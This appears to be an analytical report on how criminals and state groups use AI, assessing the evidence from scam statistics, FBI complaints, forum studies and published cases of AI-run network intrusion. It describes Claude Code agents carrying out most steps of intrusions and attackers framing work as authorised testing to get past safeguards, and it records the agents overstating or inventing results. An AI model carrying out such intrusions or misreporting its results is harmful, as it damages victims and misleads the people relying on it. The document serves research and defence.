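Here "after" is 0 before 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 1 from then on. β₂ measures any jump on that date, and β₃ measures any change in slope afterwards.

| Weekly figures | Malicious addresses | Crypto-scam reports |
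|---|---|---|
| Fitted level just before the release | 4.6 million | 950 |
| Trend before the release | +14,110 a week | +4 a week |
| Jump at the release (β₂) | +1.12 million (24%) | +722 (76%) |
| Change in trend afterwards (β₃) | −16,670 a week | +10 a week |
| Excess over the old trend at the end of the data | about 0.33 million (6%) | about 1,180 (103%) |

The later decline in reports of malicious addresses built up week by week. By Luu and Samuel's own estimates, it had cancelled about 70% of the jump by the end of the data, 48 weeks later, although they call the decline trivial next to the jump. Reports of malicious addresses therefore moved back towards their old trend, while reports of crypto scams kept moving further from theirs.

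The researchers repeated the analysis with a model that accounts for how one week's figure tends to resemble the previous week's. Both jumps remained statistically significant, but neither change in slope did. They also controlled for the price of Bitcoin, because high prices attract both investors and thieves.

A jump on a certain date doesn't show what caused it. The crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. Many customers lost money, and the collapse drew attention to fraud. The model would attribute any lasting rise in scam reports after the collapse to ChatGPT. A website's figures can also jump because more people use it, or because one large company starts sending in its reports automatically.

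The rise is also suspiciously large and fast. In the model, the number of malicious addresses rises by a quarter almost immediately, when few offenders could have built a new chatbot into their work. At the average rates that marketing researchers have found, only about 4% of a population adopts a product in its first year. ChatGPT was not the first generative AI tool either, since programmers had already been paying for others, such as GitHub Copilot, for months.

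Luu and Samuel acknowledge that their method can't establish cause. They say that a control series, meaning figures that the event should not affect, would help rule out other explanations, but they didn't use one for the malicious addresses. An analyst could compare scams that depend on fluent writing with attacks that need none, such as automated password guessing. If both jumped equally, better writing could not be the reason. An analyst could also rerun the model with false release dates. If many of these also produced large jumps, the November 2022 jump would mean little.

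Even if ChatGPT did cause the jump, a sudden rise that starts everywhere at once looks like offenders responding separately to the same event rather than learning from one another.

### What victims can report

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has collected reports of online crime for 25 years. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up 17% from 859,532 the year before, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million.

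AI-related complaints made up about 2% of complaints to the FBI and 4% of losses. Total complaints rose by 149,065, so even if every AI-related complaint was additional, they would explain only 15% of the increase. The average loss in AI-related complaints was about $40,000, compared with about $21,000 overall, but this doesn't show that AI makes a given fraud more profitable. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, where victims lose large sums with or without AI. That is about 7% of the $8.6 billion that victims lost to investment scams overall.

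The FBI said that the true AI figures could be higher, and they almost certainly are. A man in Indonesia who received affectionate messages from the Date Bait gang could not have known that ChatGPT wrote them. Victims are most likely to notice AI when it produces something startling, such as a cloned voice or a video of a celebrity, and least likely to notice it in translation and administration, which seem to be its most common uses in scam centres.

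The count may also include crimes that didn't involve AI. A victim may blame AI for a call that a person made, and someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading system" would mention AI even if the fraudsters had never used it.

IC3 can separate complaints by type of crime and amount lost. The FBI's *IC3 brochure* lists business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into paying them, at $3 billion, and romance fraud at $929 million. But complaints contain little information about offenders' skill, or whether they wrote their own prompts, bought a service or copied a friend. The AI count began in 2025, so there is no trend yet. The next few reports may show a sharp rise simply because more people have heard of deepfakes.

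AI can also increase crime without any offender using it. According to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, many forum members feared losing their ordinary IT jobs to AI, which could push them further into crime. The researchers also thought that businesses' use of poorly secured AI agents was a more pressing danger than criminals' use of AI. Either could raise the crime figures even if criminals became no more capable.

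Other attempts to measure AI's share of crime have done worse. Dupont and colleagues describe a 2025 working paper from MIT's business school that claimed 80% of ransomware attacks used AI. Security professionals quickly discredited the figure, and the school withdrew the paper.

### How far dates and populations explain the disagreement

The forum studies found curiosity about AI and disappointment with it among users, while Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that AI-run attacks had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The sources cover different people at different times.

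| Source | Period | Whom it covers | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues | January–July 2025 | Members of 21 forums, some of them vetted | Talk |
| Hughes and colleagues, first sample | November 2022–December 2025 | Members of open forums | Talk |
| Hughes and colleagues, extended sample | To July 2026 | Members of open forums | Talk |
| Anthropic's study of 832 accounts | March 2025–March 2026 | Banned users of Claude | Requests and commands |
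| Anthropic's September 2026 report | December 2025–August 2026 | Cases chosen as notable | Requests and commands |
| FBI complaint figures | 2025 | Victims, mostly American | Losses and suspicions |

Timing explains nearly all of the conflict with Dupont and colleagues, whose data end four months before Anthropic disclosed the first AI-run espionage campaign. It also explains much of the conflict with the first sample from Hughes and colleagues, which overlaps with the period covered by the September report by only about ten days. But the extended sample overlaps with that period by more than seven months, and the forums still showed little sign that AI was making offenders richer.

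Most of the remaining difference between the two kinds of source probably comes from who was observed. Everyone in an AI company's records uses AI, and the September report describes the most striking of these users. A few dozen capable intruders could do a great deal of damage without appearing in a collection of 175,290 threads, particularly if they had no reason to post. Both kinds of source show that fraudsters use AI to write and translate, that people with some skill gain from it, and that most of the methods are old.

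The two sources still differ about beginners. Guru and colleagues reported that more people of low and middling skill were using Claude in live operations by early 2026, while Hughes and colleagues found that beginners got little out of AI. They may not be describing the same people. Claude judged skill from a user's prompts and tools, so a person it rated as unskilled might be able to set up an agent and choose a target, which many newcomers to a forum can't do. Part of the disagreement could therefore come from different definitions of a beginner, but we can't tell how much from either source.

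Researchers could learn more by linking AI companies' account records with posts on criminal forums. Anthropic did this once, when it connected the British ransomware seller's account with forum advertisements. If AI companies and forum researchers matched a few hundred accounts this way, under suitable privacy rules, they could see how many of the people who do the most with AI ever post about it, and whether those who boast about using it actually do.

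## Tracing AI-run intrusion from 2025 to 2026

Accounts from the forums and the AI companies differ most on the use of AI agents to carry out most of a network intrusion while a person picks the target and makes a few decisions. Since August 2025, Anthropic has published enough cases to arrange them by date and examine how the technique spread.

### A criminal in June, a state group in September

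In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal, whom it labelled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The thefts may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code looked for ways in, collected passwords, helped the criminal move through networks and sorted the stolen files. It also read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes with demands of between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid.

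Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers GTG-1002, a group the company attributes to the Chinese state. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The group's operators gave their framework a target, and the framework split the attack into small tasks for several instances of Claude Code. A person gave approval before Claude exploited a weakness it had found, used stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, or removed data.

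Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. If an attack needed ten minutes of the operator's time for every four hours of Claude's, one person could run about 25 such attacks at once.

Anthropic found the criminal in June 2025 and the state group, GTG-1002, in mid-September. This order counts against the idea that states invent methods and criminals copy them. The criminal could not have read about GTG-1002, which became public only in November. GTG-1002 is also unlikely to have copied the criminal, because Anthropic published that case only about three weeks before it detected GTG-1002, which left very little time to build a framework.

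The order of these operations is less certain than the dates suggest, because Anthropic knows when it noticed each one but not necessarily when it began. GTG-1002 may already have been building its framework in June. The August report also covers a Chinese group that had used Claude against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases for nine months, so that operation must have begun by late 2024. The group used Claude as an adviser and programmer, and Anthropic didn't describe the group handing over the intrusion itself to Claude.

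The answer also depends on how much the agent has to do. In August, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code had made "both tactical and strategic decisions" for the criminal. In November, when presenting GTG-1002 as an escalation, it wrote that people in the earlier case had remained "very much in the loop". The criminal came first if the technique is letting an agent run commands inside victims' networks, but if people must do little except approve the agent's work, GTG-1002 came first and criminals could have copied it later. Anthropic's September 2026 report starts with GTG-1002, which makes the spread look more top-down than the company's earlier cases do.

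### Doubts about GTG-1002

Many security researchers were unconvinced by the November 2025 report. Some called it "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained to CyberScoop that it contained no *indicators of compromise*, the internet addresses and other traces defenders use to recognise an attacker. He also said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a commentary by academics, points out that without such traces, other organisations can't tell whether the same group attacked them.

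Anthropic largely agreed that the techniques were old, since the group had put its effort into connecting existing tools. The complaint about evidence is harder to answer because outsiders have to rely on the company's account of both the attack and the AI's part in it.

The weakest claim is that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic based this estimate on the speed and number of requests and on patterns of activity, but did not publish a method. If a person makes five decisions and an agent runs 1,000 commands, the AI has done 99.5% of the work as measured by actions, even if those five decisions determined whom the group attacked and what it stole.

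Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These flaws are embarrassing for a company to publish about its own product, which makes the rest of the account somewhat more believable.

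If checking took an extra hour for every four hours of Claude's work, and the attack had to wait in the meantime, one person could run only about four attacks at once instead of 25, and would lose most of the advantage.

### The cases of September 2026

The next major report came out on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Three of the report's intrusion cases involve very different attackers.

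GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation whose activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. Anthropic counted more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of drone parts. AI agents checked whether security products had recognised the group's malware, and rebuilt any that had been detected. The operators chose each target and otherwise stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instruction files. Some scheduled jobs, such as renewing stolen access, ran without human involvement.

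Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several sets of criminals it suspects are affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group. One suspected affiliate breached a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, an attacker went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The operators often gave the AI a general goal, such as finding valuable data, and let it work out the details. Anthropic wrote that the operators often may not have understood the systems they were breaking into.

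GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of the 42 targets Anthropic tracked. The stolen material included party donor and member records and about 140,000 records from a campaign platform that listed people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined some of it with older leaks in a search engine for looking up people connected to the movement they opposed.

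| Case | When | Who | What the AI did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Vietnam | Nine months, by August 2025 | Suspected Chinese spies | Gave advice and wrote code | Ran the intrusions |
| GTG-2002 | Found in June 2025 | Criminal seeking ransoms | Ran commands in networks, suggested ransoms | Directed the operation |
| GTG-1002 | Found in September 2025 | Suspected Chinese state group | Most steps of each intrusion | Chose targets, approved the main steps |
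| GTG-20006 | December 2025 to August 2026 | Suspected Russian state group | Built and repaired tools, ran parts of intrusions | Chose each target, adjusted the agents' instructions |
| GTG-50014 | December 2025 to August 2026 | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Nearly everything in some thefts | Set goals, turned data into money |
| GTG-50029 | Spring 2026 | Lone hacktivist | Scouted targets, reviewed code, checked findings | Chose targets, published data |

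The dates for GTG-20006 and GTG-50014 are those of the whole report because Anthropic didn't say when either began. The table also doesn't establish a trend in success. The hacktivist got into a third of the targets and GTG-1002 into perhaps a sixth, but political parties are usually easier to break into than large technology companies.

### What the later cases settle

Some of the complaints about GTG-1002 apply less to the 2026 cases. Anthropic published internet addresses and other traces for several of them. Microsoft, which saw the activity from the defenders' side, had also reported in July 2026 how GTG-20006 stole data through hotel Wi-Fi. Its report is evidence that the attacks happened, but Anthropic remains the main source for what Claude did in them.

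In November, Google provided better evidence of the AI's role. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google named exploit_agent. It watched for security fixes to widely used software, worked out what flaw each fix had closed, wrote an attack and launched it without waiting for a person. Google's investigators found the system on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims, so they could examine the attackers' own program, whereas the claims about GTG-1002 rest on one AI company's private records.

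Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). The label "Russian-speaking" rests on comments in the code, which reveal the language of whoever wrote them, but someone else may have run the program. One comment was an instruction to the user on where to put their API keys, which would make sense if the author expected to pass the program on.

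The discovery of exploit_agent shows that an intrusion can run without a person directing each step, which weakens earlier doubts that such attacks were possible. It doesn't establish that AI did 80% to 90% of the work in GTG-1002's September 2025 intrusions, when models were weaker, so doubts about that figure remain.

Attackers had also found ways to catch made-up results. GTG-50020, the criminal who attacked AI companies, had a workflow that retested each finding to see whether it gave access. The hacktivist used some agents to check what different AI models had found. Both methods automated the checking that had kept GTG-1002's operators busy. Not everyone checks this carefully. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, fixed two serious flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work and were probably AI-generated,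 as Otto reports.

### Why copying and a common shock look alike

Coleman, Katz and Menzel tracked when doctors in four small Illinois cities first prescribed tetracycline, an antibiotic launched in November 1953. Their book, *Medical Innovation*, became one of sociology's best-known studies of how new practices spread and a standard example of people adopting something because their colleagues had.

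Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, pointed out that the book's analysis left out the drug companies' marketing. Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year. Van den Bulte and Lilien added advertising in three medical magazines to the original data, and estimated the chance that a doctor who had not yet prescribed tetracycline would start in a given month:

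chance of adopting = F(a·x + b × colleagues who have already adopted)

F turns the total into a probability, x covers the doctor's characteristics and the amount of recent advertising, and b measures the influence of colleagues. They had 17 months of data on 121 doctors, 105 of whom adopted the drug, and four ways of measuring which colleagues mattered to whom.

Without advertising in the model, all four measures showed a significant influence. Doctors with the most exposure to colleagues who had already adopted were at two to three times the odds of adopting, compared with doctors who had none. With advertising included, none of the four was significant, and two turned negative. Going from no Lederle advertising to the highest level in the data multiplied the odds of adopting by about 3.5.

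The original analysis went wrong because advertising and the number of adopters grew over the same months. Lederle's advertising correlated at 0.68 to 0.80 with the four measures of colleagues' influence, so an analyst who left advertising out would naturally credit its effect to colleagues. The dates alone hardly separated the two explanations. The model with advertising and no colleagues scored 608.2 on a measure of misfit, where lower is better, and the best model with colleagues and no advertising scored 611.5. Van den Bulte and Lilien also relied on what they knew of the trade. In the original interviews, 57% of the doctors said a salesman first influenced them, and 7% said a colleague did.

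They found that the famous evidence for colleagues' influence disappears once the analysis allows for something else that was changing at the same time, though 121 doctors are too few to rule out a modest influence. They quote Max Weber's example of people in the street who put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain because they are all responding to the rain, not copying each other.

AI-run intrusion could have spread because models improved, even if offenders weren't copying each other. A single release that reached every offender at once would be easy to tell from copying, because it wouldn't produce an S-shaped curve in the Bass model. But models have improved through a series of releases, and offenders differ in how good a model they need to run an intrusion. A skilled attacker can work with a poor model, while a beginner needs one that rarely makes mistakes. Adoption could therefore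 follow an S-shaped curve without any copying.

Suppose the model quality that offenders need follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the best model improves steadily from 30 by 20 points a year. Each offender adopts the technique as soon as a model is good enough for them, without knowing what anyone else is doing:

| Time | Quality of the best model | Share of offenders who have adopted |
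|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 2% |
| 6 months | 40 | 16% |
| 1 year | 50 | 50% |
| 18 months | 60 | 84% |
| 2 years | 70 | 98% |

This is almost exactly Rogers's curve. Because skilled people adopt first and unskilled people follow, the technique would also appear to pass from experts to ordinary criminals, though no such transfer takes place in the example. Van den Bulte and Lilien describe the same effect with prices. If a product gets steadily cheaper and people differ in what they are willing to pay, sales follow an S-curve without any contagion.

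Researchers can separate the two with better data. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar et al., 2011) did find contagion between people in a social network after accounting for marketing, and a person's influence depended on how heavily they used the product. An equivalent study of offenders would need the date each began using an agent for intrusions, a record of who was in contact with whom, and a measure of how good the available models were each month. AI companies have the dates and the model releases, but only fragments of the contact record, such as shared internet addresses.

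### Four explanations for the later cases

Imitation, packaged tools, better models and closer attention by AI companies could each explain why Anthropic found AI-run intrusions among so many kinds of attackers in 2026. All four could be true at once, but each should leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What the published reports contain |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Copied instruction files, contact between attackers, new cases following news of old ones | No link between the September 2026 cases; likely copying within groups |
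| Packaged tools | The same code in unrelated attacks, new cases following a tool's release | Several named tools in use, but no dates of adoption |
| Common shock from better models | Unconnected attackers starting soon after a release, with different home-made scaffolding | Unconnected attackers and different scaffolding, but no start dates or model versions for most cases |
| Changed detection or reporting | More cases with a new detector than with the old one on the same records | Statements that Anthropic improved its detectors, but no comparison |

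Anthropic wrote that the cases in its September 2026 report "shared no connection". If it looked for links and found none, that is fairly strong evidence that these attackers did not copy one another directly. They could still have read about GTG-1002 in the news and imitated it. All the cases came after Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002 in November 2025, but that timing is not evidence of imitation, because the report covers only activity that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards.

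Similar methods are also weak evidence that a technique spread from one attacker to another. Both GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with security testing tools, and both presented the work as authorised testing. Security testers commonly use Kali, and an attacker who wants the same tools would think of it without help. The same unusual mistake in two attackers' instruction files would be much better evidence. Anthropic has many of these files and could compare them for shared text, which would be more useful than another case study.

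Members of the same group probably did copy one another. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used their own tools but followed much the same sequence, from collecting credentials to extortion, and Anthropic concluded that they belonged to one operation. In its separate cases of online propaganda, Anthropic also found someone building a course to teach others an AI workflow, so offenders do sometimes teach these methods.

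The evidence for downloaded tools is the most direct. Anthropic wrote that several of the operations ran on public agent frameworks or programs derived from them, and named GTG-50020 and the hacktivist as users of frameworks like PentAGI. Google saw PentAGI used to scan organisations across Asia, and another framework, CAIRN, used in activity that included an American aerospace target. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports on a third framework.

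These tools can't explain every case, since GTG-1002 and the Russian spies each built their own framework. A framework has to call a model, so a tool that was nearly useless with one year's models may work well with the next year's. If attackers took up PentAGI in 2026, the reason could be the tool, the model it called or a friend's recommendation. Comparing the months after a new tool came out with the months after a new model came out would help, but the published cases don't include the dates needed.

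**Better models** could explain why attackers in several countries, with different aims and no known contact, all began giving agents most of the work within about a year. Several of them wrote their own scaffolding. The pattern resembles Max Weber's example of people opening their umbrellas at the same time because it has started to rain, not because they are responding to each other. The timing of the earliest cases also fits, since Anthropic made Claude Code generally available in May 2025, together with stronger models, and found the criminal using it in June.

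GTG-50020's attempts to reach an unreleased Claude model suggest that at least one attacker thought a better model was worth considerable effort. Anthropic reported that none of the intrusion cases used its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. If model quality matters most, attackers who obtain models like these should gain an advantage over others.

Anthropic could test this directly by running the hacktivist's instruction files in a laboratory network, first with a model from early 2025 and then with the one the hacktivist used. If the older model failed and the newer one succeeded, the technique must have depended on the improvement, and copying GTG-1002 a year earlier would not have been enough. The test wouldn't show how the hacktivist got the idea.

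After the criminal case, Anthropic began building a classifier for that kind of activity. After GTG-1002, it expanded its detection again and began developing systems to spot autonomous attacks early. The company was therefore looking much harder for AI-run intrusions in 2026 than in early 2025, and would have found more of them even if their number had stayed the same. It also chose the most novel cases to publish.

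Findings from outside Anthropic reduce this worry. Besides Google's discovery, *BOSSAI* (2026), by the security company Acronis, describes one operator who used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. Security companies found these cases without Anthropic's classifiers, although they too were looking harder for AI in 2026. Google also counted 22 software flaws in August that attackers had exploited before the makers knew of them, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI helping attackers find flaws could explain the rise, but defenders were also using AI to investigate attacks and may have been noticing more of what was already there.

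The evidence suggests that AI-run intrusion spread more through better models and downloadable tools than through criminals copying states. The criminal started early, later attackers had no known links to one another, and their home-made frameworks varied. Better detection probably explains part of the number of known cases, but not the existence of a program like exploit_agent. This ranking is a judgement based on about a dozen cases, and a comparison of instruction files could still overturn it.

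### Whether ordinary offenders can do it

The September cases don't show that AI-run intrusion has become standard among criminals. Anthropic called them atypical, and the attackers had more to work with than an ordinary offender can expect.

The hacktivist comes closest, as one person with no known organisation who paid nothing for the model because the attacks ran on stolen API keys. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into the kind of threat that used to require a well-resourced group. But the person also built a scanner to find exposed keys and, with Claude's help, developed a working attack on a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. Anthropic doesn't say what the hacktivist could do before, so we can't tell whether Claude made a beginner dangerous or helped a good programmer work faster.

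The ShinyHunters cases are better evidence that AI can replace knowledge, because the operators often didn't understand the systems they broke into. One of them carelessly left their own server address and passwords exposed. Unlike isolated beginners, though, they had large supplies of stolen credentials, channels for selling data and the name of a gang that victims had reason to fear. An ordinary offender with the same AI would still have to get a frightened company to pay and then collect the money safely, which the hacktivist avoided by not asking for money.

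The only rough measure of how common AI-run intrusion was comes from Anthropic's ban study, in which 6.5% of accounts had used Claude for lateral movement by March 2026. Many of those users probably asked for help with a single step, so the number who handed most of an intrusion to an agent may be much lower. But the figure also misses attackers who use a stolen login to go straight to a company's online database without moving between computers.

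Google expects AI-run intrusion to keep getting easier. Its analysts think attackers are highly likely to keep using such frameworks, because they are easy to start with and extend. Matthews reports that Google also warned the technology could make attacks more accessible to criminals with limited expertise. Both forecasts are reasonable. By autumn 2026, states, organised gangs and at least one capable individual had carried out AI-run intrusions, but the public cases do not include a clear example of someone without skill, money or contacts who carried one out and profited.

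Anthropic's reasoning about costs suggests that such people would first become visible in attacks on small firms, because an agent that does the work cheaply makes it worthwhile to attack targets that were never worth a hacker's time. Incident investigators should then find AI-run break-ins at businesses such as dentists and builders' merchants, by attackers who have no gang behind them and demand ransoms of a few hundred dollars.
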